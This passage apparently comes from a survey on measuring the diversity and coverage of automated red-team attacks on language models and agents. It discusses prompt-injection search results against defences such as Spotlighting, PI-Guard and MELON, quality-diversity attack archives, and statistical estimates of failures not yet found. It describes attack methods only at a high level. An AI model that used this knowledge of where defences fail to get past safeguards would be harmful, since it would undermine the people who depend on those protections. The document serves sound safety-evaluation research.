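These two searches, compared earlier, found 24 vulnerabilities (Exploit) and 81 (Explore) when run alone. Together they found 96 and reached an ASR of 52.4%, higher than either alone. Exploit's total is low partly because the Exploit-only version was designed to work only on candidates from an initial study of the agent.

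He and colleagues also measured evenness. When Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attacks, the consequences had a normalized entropy of 0.903 and a Simpson index of 0.736. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, these fell to 0.593 and 0.475. The evenness of methods varied little across the four attacker models, with entropies between 0.765 and 0.794. A tester who measured only methods would have missed that the smaller model's attacks had a narrower range of consequences.

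The consequence scores must use broader groups or average over separate domains, which makes them hard to compare with those of other studies. They cannot describe one distribution over the 43 distinct consequences that the system counted with Gemini 3.7 Flash, because an entropy of 0.903 over 43 categories would require a Simpson index above 0.9.

The researchers then repeated the search against three defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted content so the model can recognize it. PI-Guard uses a trained model to detect injections. MELON reruns the agent with the user's task masked to find actions that don't depend on that task. The last column is for AgentDyn, a second agent benchmark.

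| Defence | Vulnerabilities found | Distinct consequences | Distinct methods | ASR on AgentDojo (share of tests) | ASR on AgentDyn (share of tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 43 | 6 | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 89 | 40 | 6 | 45.9% | 36.3% |
| MELON | 78 | 37 | 6 | 51.0% | 30.6% |
| PI-Guard | 84 | 38 | 6 | 42.0% | 29.8% |

Of the defences, MELON left the fewest vulnerabilities, but it hardly changed the attack success rate on AgentDojo. All six attack methods still succeeded at least once under every defence.

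Each reduction in vulnerabilities is the difference between the totals of two separate searches, so it does not show which vulnerabilities a defence removed. A search under a defence can miss vulnerabilities that remain and find others that the first search missed. With Spotlighting, for example, the attacks misused 58 of the agents' action tools, compared with 52 without any defence. The Spotlighting search found seven fewer vulnerabilities, but this could be ordinary variation between searches. Replaying the original 96 attacks against each defence would show more directly which ones it blocks.

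The number of combinations probably also overstates the number of failure modes. Two vulnerabilities can differ only in their consequence, such as which tool the agent misuses, and one fix to how the agent reads calendar entries might remove both.

### Quality-diversity archives

AUTOPI and ASPIRE measure coverage after the attacks, while a *quality-diversity archive* builds coverage into the search. The archive is a grid whose axes are features of attacks, and each cell keeps the best attack found so far for its combination of features. A new attack can replace only the one in its own cell, so a very successful attack cannot remove weaker attacks of other kinds.

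Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this method to language models with a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Each round of the search takes four steps:

1. Pick an existing attack from the archive and a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose attacks are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit the new cell's risk category and style, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
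3. Send the new attack to the target.
4. Have a judge model compare the response with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and keep the attack with the more unsafe response.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 attacks in the archive drew unsafe responses from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The paper calls this figure an attack success rate (ASR), but because the archive holds one attack per cell, it is closer to coverage. A version that wrote every new attack from scratch did worse, which suggests that an attack in one cell is a useful starting point for attacks in other cells.

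Wang and colleagues use a larger grid, with 14 risk categories and 11 styles, to train four attacker models that specialize in different styles. Their version of coverage is the share of cells that contain any attack, and their *QD-Score* is the sum of the harmfulness scores of the best attack in each cell. If three cells in a four-cell grid have best scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the fourth is empty, coverage is 75% and the QD-Score is 1.8. The cell with a score of 0.1 counts as covered even though its attack barely works. Wang and colleagues report gains of 27.63% in coverage and 25.97% in QD-Score over earlier training methods.

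*T-MAP* (2026) extends the approach to agents that use tools, with a grid of eight risk categories and eight styles. It warns that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity", because an attacker could fill most of the grid by presenting the same sequence of tool calls in different styles. It therefore also counts the distinct sequences of tool calls that carried out a harmful goal. T-MAP found an average of 21.8 of these over five environments, while a baseline modeled on Rainbow Teaming found 12.8. But 57.8% of T-MAP's archived attacks fully achieved the harmful goal, compared with 32.5% of the baseline's. T-MAP's lead is nearly the same on both measures (1.7 and 1.8 times the baseline), so the extra sequences may come mainly from having more successes. Comparing equal numbers of successes, as in *AUTOPI*, would help show whether T-MAP's successes are also more varied.

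### When the taxonomy also guides the search

An attacker that works through a list has an advantage when testers score it on the same list. AUTOPI's high coverage could therefore partly reflect its instructions rather than the real variety of its attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis tested this in two ways. First, they compared the intended labels with the detected ones in 132 scenarios that the sweep's injections broke. The labelers found the intended sub-technique in 73% of them, the intended technique in 78% and the intended class in 85%, so the labels did not simply repeat the instructions.

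They also measured diversity with embeddings, which need no taxonomy. They masked the attacker's goal in each text and instructed the encoder to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. In samples of 98 successes, the sweep and PIMiner were nearly equal, with mean cosine distances of 0.47 and 0.45, and both had a Vendi score of 9.7. With a second encoder, PIMiner scored higher on both measures. In scenarios that the fixed attack did not break, the sweep scored higher with both encoders.

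This check supports the sweep's lead over CtH and AutoDojo better than its lead over PIMiner. It is also weak, because the encoder still responds to wording. When Damianakis and Psounis used the same encoder to group benchmark templates, pairs from different benchmarks with identical technique sets fell into the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. A fairer test would score all four attackers on a taxonomy that none of them had used.

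Circularity is a problem when comparing attackers, but much less of a problem for a developer who only wants to know which listed techniques still work. Trying every technique on the list is sensible for that purpose.

The problem is more serious in Wang and colleagues' work, where the training reward includes labels from a model. The reward multiplies three scores: how harmful the response is, how well it fits the requested risk category, and how well the attack fits the requested style. In their first set of tests, the same small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, judged style for both the reward and the final measurement. An attacker can then raise its measured coverage by learning what this judge mistakes for a different style.

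Rainbow Teaming files each attack under the cell that the rewriting model was told to fill, rather than using a style classifier, because Samvelyan and colleagues think classifiers may be inaccurate. But models do not always follow instructions. In AUTOPI, filing attacks by intended technique would have put 22% of those 132 successes under a technique that the labelers did not find in the text.

### Labeling errors

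Small labeling errors can have a large effect on coverage because one success is enough to count a category. Suppose a technique never works, but the labeler wrongly reports it in 0.5% of successful attacks. If the errors are independent, an attacker with 98 successes has a 39% chance of being credited with the technique, and an attacker with 788 successes has a 98% chance. In the AUTOPI comparison, such errors would mostly have helped CtH and PIMiner, which had many successes.

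The available checks suggest that models label these texts fairly consistently. On 300 attacks in the PIAtlas study, a model's labels were compared with those of the taxonomy's first author, giving an F1 score (which combines missed and false labels) of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. However, that author had helped to design the categories, and an outsider might read the definitions differently.

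The AUTOPI study labeled finer categories. A single model call labeled sub-techniques with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87, so about one label in nine was wrong before the vote among three calls. The provider's safety filter also blocked some calls, which left out 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's on AgentDojo. This may have slightly lowered their coverage.

Testers can reduce the effect of stray labels by counting a category only when it has several successes. The PIAtlas survey of benchmarks does something similar, counting a class only if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates belong to it.

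Errors in judging success matter too. Mitra (2026) used a program that looks for refusal phrases in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, and estimated from a sample of 50 responses that it misjudged about 12%. In most of these errors, the program counted an ambiguous response as a refusal, which would tend to hide successes rather than add false ones.

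### Broad and narrow categories

The choice of categories can decide the result of a comparison, even when the successful attacks being counted are the same. AUTOPI's sweep, PIMiner and CtH each cover all six of PIAtlas's classes. Of its 34 techniques, the sweep covers 31, PIMiner 22 and CtH 21. Of its 132 sub-techniques, the sweep covers 78 (59%), while PIMiner covers 36% and CtH 29%.

Coverage of very broad categories also stops being informative early. Wei and colleagues group 47 vulnerabilities into six categories, so six successes, one in each category, can give full coverage. Finding the other 41 vulnerabilities would not change the figure.

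Adding an axis to a grid can lower coverage even when the attacks stay the same. Mitra used a grid of 216 cells, made from six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 cells, or 16.7%. Mitra also reports at least ten combinations of strategy and encoding for each target model. Without the length axis, there are only 36 possible combinations, so coverage would be at least 28%. A filled cell does not necessarily represent a successful attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied with any of the attacks, but its archive still contained them.

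There is no standard way to divide attacks into techniques. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier schemes and found that one lists 29 techniques and another lists five. They call their own six classes a heuristic and accept that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably be merged. Their evidence for using six is that none of the 1,488 categories in the earlier schemes required a seventh class, although 709 of those categories describe something other than how the text is constructed.

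Until researchers agree on how to categorize techniques and failures, papers that report coverage should include their taxonomy and, where possible, give results at more than one of its levels. A lead in coverage is more convincing if it holds at several levels rather than just one.

### Failures outside the list

A test suite can cover every class in a taxonomy and still miss a serious weakness that nobody has listed. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out where an injection appears, so an attacker that discovers a new place to hide instructions gains no coverage. PIAtlas also adds a new class only after the attack has appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, among other conditions. This rule keeps the classes stable, but a new kind of attack may be in use for some time before it is added. Archives have the same limitation, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that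 Rainbow Teaming's categories are fixed in advance.

ASPIRE's count is more open-ended, with no fixed maximum, because its models can propose new consequences during the search. But the total depends on how finely those models distinguish one consequence from another. The Explore part's instructions prohibit renaming a consequence it has already found, but two systems that follow this rule could still count differently. ASPIRE's total of 96 vulnerabilities is therefore not directly comparable with other systems' totals.

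Categories can also form during the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks into "species" by the compatibility of their texts, without a grid. This can separate kinds of attack that nobody listed in advance, but it again has the weaknesses of text distances. The groups also cover only what the search has reached, so judging how much remains requires statistical estimates of the categories not yet found.

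## Overlap between red teams and the failures none has found

The number of failures that two red teams both find can help estimate how many remain unfound. There may be few left if the second team mostly reports failures the first already knew, but there are probably many more if most of its finds are new. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate an animal population from the animals they catch twice, and software testers have borrowed their formulas.

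### Two teams

Suppose team A finds 30 failure modes, team B finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. Team A has found half of B's modes. If B's list is a fair sample of all the modes, A has found about half of the total, so the total is about 60. Together the teams know of 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, which leaves about 20 unfound. This method is *capture-recapture*. For teams with n_A and n_B finds, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

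$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}$$

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It is 75 with 8 modes in common and 50 with 12.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) provides data for checking the formula against a known total. Dong planted faults in 140 items of scientific data and looked for them with an AI auditor and a conventional checking program. The program flagged 92 of the faulty items, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112, so they had 45 in common. The formula gives 92 × 65 / 45 ≈ 133, which is close to 140. The estimate is slightly low because the two methods tended to flag the same items. The auditor flagged 49% of the items the program flagged, but only 42% of the rest.

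The formula assumes that the teams are independent, so the second team is no more likely to find a mode the first team found than one it missed. Teams that share methods break this assumption. Suppose there are 60 failure modes, but both teams use a method that can reach only 40 of them. If one team still finds 30 and the other 20, the expected overlap is 30 × 20 / 40 = 15, and the formula estimates 40 modes in total. Together the teams have found 35 modes, so they conclude that 5 remain, when 25 actually do. They would reach the same conclusion if there were 600 modes, because the formula estimates only how many modes their shared method can reach.

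Teams can also overlap too much without sharing a method, because some failures are easy for everyone to find. They overlap too little when they divide up the work. If one team tests only jailbreaks and the other only prompt injections, they may find only two failures in common, and the formula then gives a total of 300.

Running one AI model repeatedly is a poor substitute for using separate teams. In another of Dong's tests, an AI auditor looked for errors in 110 faulty programs. It flagged 10.7% of them in a single reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. If the readings had been independent, each with a 10.7% chance of flagging any given program, eight would have flagged about 60%. Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised the share of faulty programs flagged to 48.2%, but it also raised the share of correct programs flagged from 16.0% to 36.0%.

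### People and machines

The most detailed evidence on whether people and machines find different failures comes from ordinary software bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed over 18 months, then had ten AI models search the original code. The best run found 20.8% of these bugs. A panel of AI judges also reviewed a sample of findings that were not on the maintainers' list and confirmed 84% of them as real bugs.

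All the models also reported a similar mix of bug types, which differed from the maintainers' mix. Local errors such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the models' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. For incomplete handling of inputs, the shares were 8% and 18%. Even within one bug type, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. An estimate of the total based on two runs of this model would therefore be too low, while one based on a single run and the maintainers' list could be too high.

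However, the maintainers' list contains the bugs they chose to fix, and people asked to search for bugs might find others. The overlap can also vary between models. In *Active-SWE* (2026), 9.6% of the valid bugs GPT-5.5 found matched previously recorded ones, compared with 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Evidence from red teaming itself is less direct. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by users to defeat protected language models in 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation generally did better on challenges that called for systematic search, while manual work sometimes did better on those that called for creative reasoning.

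This fits the idea that people and programs complement each other, but it doesn't measure how much their findings overlap. Users also chose whether to automate, so the more skilled ones may have done so more often. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions.

There is even less evidence on how red-teamers' backgrounds affect which failures they find. *STAR* (2024) notes that most participants in earlier red-teaming studies were white and heterosexual and that most attacks were in English, and warns that risks to other groups may go undetected. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the experience of Microsoft's red team to argue for including subject experts and people from different cultures. Both give plausible reasons to vary a team, but neither counts the failures that one group finds and another misses.

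Background seems to affect what people recognize as a failure. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites evidence that members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other people did. If two teams saw the same response, only one might therefore report it, which would lower their overlap and raise the estimated total number of failures.

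### Failures seen once or twice

A tester with only one suite can use the failure modes that appear in it once or twice. Suppose 100 successful attacks reveal 40 failure modes, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success reveals a new mode is the number of modes seen once, f₁, divided by the number of successes, n:

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{12}{100}=12\%$$

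To see why, we can set aside each success in turn and check whether its mode appears among the other 99. It is missing in 12 cases, so 12% of the successes would have revealed a new mode if they had come last. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

The 12% applies only to successful attempts, so if one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new mode is about 1.2%.

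The estimate also assumes that each success reveals one mode. If the 12 modes seen once came from three successes, only 3% of successes would have revealed a mode that no other success did. The formula would still give 12%, because it estimates the expected number of new modes per success.

*Chao's estimator* uses the modes seen once and twice to estimate the total number of modes. If S is the number seen so far and f₂ the number seen twice, then

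$$\hat S=S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=40+\frac{12^2}{2\times 6}=52$$

Some versions multiply the added term by (n − 1)/n, which makes little difference here.

The result means that there are probably at least 52 modes, and there could be many more. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that a small probability of finding something new can always be divided among arbitrarily many rare kinds. The 12% in this example could come from a dozen modes or from thousands, and 100 successes are not enough to rule out the larger number.

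### Comparing suites of different sizes

A suite with more successes has an advantage in any count of failure modes, which is why the AUTOPI study compared random samples of equal size. *Rarefaction* calculates the average result of such sampling exactly. If mode j appears n_j times among the larger suite's n successes, the expected number of modes in a sample of k is

$$E[S_k]=\sum_j\left[1-\binom{n-n_j}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

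The fraction is the probability that the sample misses mode j. Suppose one suite has 100 successes spread evenly over 20 modes, and another has 20 successes covering 15 modes. A random 20 successes from the larger suite would cover 13.6 modes on average, so the smaller suite is more varied for its size.

Without this correction, a large number of failures can look like a wide variety. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's error rate and the number of clusters its failures form, and concludes that models which fail more often tend to fail in more diverse ways. That may be true, but a higher error rate also means there are more failures to cluster, which could by itself increase the number of clusters.

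### Attackers that learn as they search

Software testers have the most experience with these estimates, which they use in *fuzzing*, the testing of a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will take a new path. That chance is also an upper limit on the chance that the input will reveal a new kind of crash, as long as each new kind of crash counts as a new path.

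Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million, and AFL had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach, according to Chao's estimator. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million and the estimated share had risen to 97.9%.

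The total implied by these percentages was less steady than the percentages themselves, falling from about 6,400 paths after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24. The 24-hour estimate implied that roughly 110 paths remained, but AFL found about 300 more by the end of the week, bringing its total to 5,392.

One possible reason is that AFL learns during the search. It keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them to make further inputs, so the chance of reaching a given path changes over time, but the formulas assume it stays fixed. Testers call the resulting error *adaptive bias*. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers of this kind. A tester who relies on them might need to run the search orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

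Estimates of the total have a similar problem. Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators and found that all predicted "false peaks", where the fuzzer reached the predicted maximum and then kept finding new code. Adaptive bias may not be the only cause. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback.

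Many automated red-team attackers also learn from their successes, so the same caution applies to them. In an extreme case, an attacker settles on one attack and succeeds with it 1,000 times. No mode appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero and the search looks complete. A tester can avoid adaptive bias by freezing the attacker and drawing a fresh set of independent attacks from it. Even then, the estimate covers only what that attacker is likely to find, and another attacker might find many new failures.

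### Uses on language models

Few studies have applied these methods to language models, and most of those count something other than attacks. For example, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good-Turing to estimate how much a model knows but has not yet expressed. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known failure modes grows only logarithmically as failures accumulate, but says that the direct test, counting the modes in samples of increasing size, has yet to be done.

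The closest use to red teaming is by Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They ask when new kinds of failure have become rare enough for a developer to stop testing an AI agent. Ordinary confidence limits for the Good-Turing estimate assume a sample size chosen in advance. A developer who checks the result after every test and stops as soon as it looks good may just have had a lucky run.

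Their solution is an upper limit that, with 95% probability, holds after every test at once. It works through imaginary bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda(u-Z)$$

where Z is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a test without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and a test with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance were still at least 10%, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. Reaching that sum is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. In this simple version, it would take 62 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

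Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and grouped the failures into 538 categories. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% per session. That is a weak assurance, because only about 15% of sessions contained any failure, so a 10% limit still allows about two-thirds of future failures to be of a new kind.

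The method is also hard to apply to red teaming. The test sessions must resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way so that the developer can reweight them. Red teams choose attacks because they might work, and usually nobody knows how often real users would try the same ones. The limit also ignores severity, so a catastrophic failure counts the same as an equally rare trivial one.

### When two finds are the same

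All of these estimates depend on deciding which findings are the same failure mode. If the teams in the two-team example describe five of their ten shared modes so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimated total doubles to 120. If someone instead wrongly matches five extra pairs, the overlap rises to 15 and the estimate falls to 40.

Chao's estimator is sensitive to the same problem. If a labeler mistakes three repeats of common failures for new modes, the number of modes seen once rises from 12 to 15 and the estimate rises from 52 to about 62. If the labeler counts each of the 100 successes as its own mode, the Good-Turing estimate is 100%, and a version of Chao's formula for cases where no mode appears twice gives about 5,000 modes.

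Paina and colleagues counted two bugs as the same if one repair would fix both, which is also the test for failure modes. When an AI judge applied this rule to findings that experts had already matched, about 99% of the matches it declared were correct, and it found 98% of the true matches. The rule may be harder to apply to language models because retraining against one attack can also change how the model responds to others.

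False positives can also distort the estimates. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents agreed that a software vulnerability was real until a single test showed it was not. If two teams report the same false positive, it adds to their overlap and can make the search look more complete than it is. Testers should reproduce each failure before counting it, even when several teams have reported it.

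## Comparing attackers by which targets they break

An attacker's response profile is its success rate against each target. It records only the results of the attacks, unlike text distances and technique counts, which describe what the attacker does. Two attackers that succeed equally often against each target therefore have the same profile, even if their texts have nothing in common. Comparing profiles requires no encoder or list of techniques, but every attacker has to be tested against the same several targets.

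### Replaying attacks on nine models

Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the July 2026 experiment mentioned in the introduction. An early version of GPT-Red attacked nine fixed models, and the attacks it found for one model did not always work on the other eight. In preliminary runs against a single model, attackers had often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues conclude that, with nine models, the attacker learned to look for each model's weaknesses instead of using one attack on all of them.

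Failed transfers can have a simpler explanation, which is that some targets are harder to break than others. Suppose there are three targets, and the attacks found for each one also work on every weaker one:

| Attacks found on | ASR on weak target | ASR on medium target | ASR on strong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak target | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium target | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Strong target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

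Three of the six transfers fail, but a single ranking by strength explains all six results, and the attacks in the last row make the others unnecessary. It would be better evidence that two targets have different weaknesses if the attacks found on each failed on the other.

Strength clearly matters in other results from the same project. On one task, later versions of the attacker outperformed earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. Attacks collected while training GPT-Red also succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. But the nine-model experiment was designed to reveal differences in kind, because Wallace and colleagues found it most useful to include models that resist different types of attack.

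Luck can also make attacks seem specific to one target. An attacker that searches for successes will keep some attacks that worked only by chance, and these may fail on a second try even against the original target. A fair comparison therefore requires retrying the attacks on the original target as well as testing them on the new ones.

The experiment also shows that a tester has to decide whether a row of the payoff matrix represents a fixed set of attacks or an attacker that can adapt to each target. One attacker produced all nine sets of attacks, and the rows differ if each set is a row. If the attacker is the row, there is only one, and it may have no zeros, since the finished GPT-Red had some success against every model it trained against. A tester can replay fixed attacks to measure how specialized they are, or let the attacker adapt to measure what it can break.

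### Mixtures and redundant attackers

Each row of a payoff matrix can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each target. In the four-attacker example from the introduction, A and A′ are both at (0.8, 0), B is at (0, 0.4) and C is at (0.1, 0.1). Splitting the tries evenly between A and B gives the point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.2). Every mixture of A and B lies on the line between them.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of all such mixtures the *empirical gamescape*. It is the convex hull of the rows, the smallest shape without dents that contains all of them. The paper develops the idea for agents that play one another, but it also applies when attackers and targets are separate groups.

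An agent is *redundant* if some mixture of the other agents gets the same results. Adding a redundant agent makes the matrix larger but doesn't change the shape of the gamescape. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors increases the matrix from three rows to four, but the gamescape is still the same triangle. The simplest redundant agent is a *clone*, which gets the same results as one other agent. A′, for example, is a clone of A. An attacker with rates of 40% and 20% would also be redundant, because a tester could get the same results by alternating between A and B.

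This averaging works for success rates per try. If each entry is the chance of at least one success in several tries, a mixture can do better than the average of its parts. With two tries against target 1, A has a 96% chance of succeeding and B has no chance, so the average is 48%. An attacker that picks A or B at random for each try has a 64% chance.

C is not redundant, because no mixture of A and B has a 10% success rate against each target. Adding C turns the gamescape from a line into a triangle, although an equal mixture of A and B is better than C against both targets. The gamescape grows whenever an attacker is different, even if it is only worse. A tester can correct for this by adding an imaginary attacker that never succeeds. C is then redundant, because it gets the same results as using A in 12.5% of tries, B in 25% and the imaginary attacker in the rest.

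### Rank

The *rank* of the matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A and B have rank 2, and adding A′ or C does not change the rank. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the rank limits how many dimensions the gamescape needs. They plot four populations of 40 agents, each with a different basic structure, and each needs only one or two dimensions.

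Rank is *clone-invariant*, meaning that adding clones does not change it, but it has weaknesses as a measure of diversity. It cannot exceed the number of targets, so a test with two targets can never show more than two independent attackers. The attackers ordered by strength in the table above also have rank three, the same as three specialists that each break a different target.

The third weakness is that rank ignores the size of a difference. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players. One plays rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and the other plays rock 98% and scissors 2%. Including both can raise the rank by one, although they play almost identically.

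### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues propose a measure that gives small differences little weight. If M is the payoff matrix and I is the identity matrix, the *expected cardinality* is

$$EC=\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(I-(L+I)^{-1}\bigr)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i},\qquad L=MM^{\top}$$

where Tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of L. Each entry of L multiplies two attackers' rates target by target and adds up the products. It is large when both attackers often break the same targets.

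The name "expected cardinality" refers to the average number of agents drawn by a determinantal point process, which selects random groups and favors those whose members differ. The chance of drawing a group is proportional to the determinant of its part of L, which is the squared volume of the box that the group's rows span. Two identical rows span no area, so the process never draws two agents with identical rows together.

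For A and B, L has 0.64 and 0.16 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The possible groups have these weights:

- nobody: 1
- A alone: 0.64
- B alone: 0.16
- A and B together: 0.64 × 0.16 = 0.1024

The weights add up to 1.9024, so the average number drawn is (0.64 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.1024) / 1.9024 ≈ 0.53.

Adding A′ raises the score to 0.70. The process never draws A and A′ together, but it can now draw either one, so the chance of drawing no attacker falls from 53% to 38%. The clone doubles the eigenvalue for A's direction from 0.64 to 1.28, which raises its contribution to the score from 0.39 to 0.56. More clones would raise the contribution further, but each eigenvalue contributes less than 1, so the score cannot exceed the rank. With A, B and any number of clones of A, the score stays below 1.14.

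The Vendi score, which earlier measured the effective number of unrelated texts, can also compare response profiles. The tester *normalizes* each row by dividing it by its length, so that only its direction matters. The similarity between two attackers is then the cosine similarity of their rows, which is 1 for A and A′ and 0 for A and B. These similarities form the same matrix as in the earlier example of two unrelated texts and a copy, so adding A′ lowers the score from 2 to about 1.89.

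| Suite | Rank | Expected cardinality | Expected cardinality, normalized rows | Vendi score, normalized rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 2 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A, A′, B | 2 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 1.89 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 0.54 | 1.17 | 1.89 |

The clone lowers the Vendi score and raises expected cardinality because only the Vendi score divides by the number of attackers. The Vendi score depends on how evenly the attackers are spread over the different directions, and a clone makes the spread less even. Expected cardinality adds up how strongly the suite covers each direction, and a clone makes one direction stronger. Neither score is clone-invariant, so a tester who does not want clones to count needs to merge them first.

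Without normalization, expected cardinality can also rank suites in the wrong order. A and its clone score higher than A and B because A's success rate is twice B's. Perez Nieves and colleagues chose the measure partly because it still works when a population contains duplicates, whereas the determinant of L falls to zero. But it may also reward those duplicates. In their example, adding a second rock to rock-paper-scissors gives a score of 1.67, compared with 1.50 for the original three strategies by the same formula. Adding a new strategy that beats all three gives 2.15, so a search guided by the measure would choose that strategy over the clone. With A and B, it would choose the clone over C.

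The score also depends on the units. Writing the success rates as percentages (80 and 40 instead of 0.8 and 0.4) makes the eigenvalues so large that A and B score 2.00 with or without the clone. Papers that report expected cardinality should therefore state the scale of the payoffs.

Normalizing the rows removes the problem of units and puts A and B ahead of A and A′. But it removes all information about strength, so an attacker that breaks both targets in 1% of tries looks the same as one that breaks both every time. Perez Nieves and colleagues state that expected cardinality cannot exceed half the rank when the rows are normalized, but this is true only if the rank equals the number of agents. A and A′ have rank 1, so the limit would be 0.50, but they score 0.67.

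The last two rows of the table have the same normalized scores, although one suite contains a clone and the other contains C. A and B already lie along the only two axes, so any third attacker would give the same scores. With only two targets, these measures can show that A and B differ but not whether a third attacker adds anything.

The measures also differ in how well they separate specialists from sets of attacks ranked by strength. Three specialists that each always break a different target have an expected cardinality of 1.50, only slightly above the 1.46 for the three sets in the strength table. The Vendi score separates them much better, with 3 for the specialists and 1.85 for the sets in the table.

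### Different behavior and different results

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separates measures of *behavioral diversity*, the variety in what agents do, from measures of *response diversity*, the variety in their results against different opponents. Expected cardinality measures response diversity. A red-team attacker's behavior is the messages it writes and the actions it takes, so text distances and technique counts both measure behavioral diversity.

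Liu and colleagues measure behavior by how often an agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. They consider a new agent behaviorally diverse if these frequencies differ from those of the existing agents. They measure its response diversity as the squared distance from its row to the nearest point of the existing gamescape. If the suite contains A and B, A′ has a distance of 0 and C has a distance of 0.05.

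Distance from the gamescape has the same weakness as the gamescape, because an attacker can be far from the gamescape just because it is bad. An attacker that never breaks either target would score 0.128, while one that breaks each target in half its tries would score 0.098. Liu and colleagues combine the distance with an ordinary reward for winning. They still found that the distance could push an agent toward worse results from a poor starting point, so they apply it only after training the agent on the other goals.

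The two types can disagree because a small change in behavior can have a large effect on results. Liu and colleagues give the example of a maze, where one different turn can decide whether the agent gets out. The placement of an attack had a similarly large effect in the *GitInject* tests.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with game-playing agents give some support for using both diversity of behavior and diversity of results. In a simulated football game, agents trained with both had the largest goal difference against the built-in opponents and won an average of 60% of matches against agents trained by the other methods. The results were less clear in a simpler game with some rock-paper-scissors structure. *Exploitability*, which is how much the players could gain by switching to their best replies, was 0.13 with both kinds of diversity and with neither. It rose to 0.41 with behavioral diversity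 alone, which means those agents were much easier to beat. Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is a poor way to judge a whole population, and using both kinds scored slightly better on their preferred measure in most comparisons.

### When attackers with the same profile exploit different flaws

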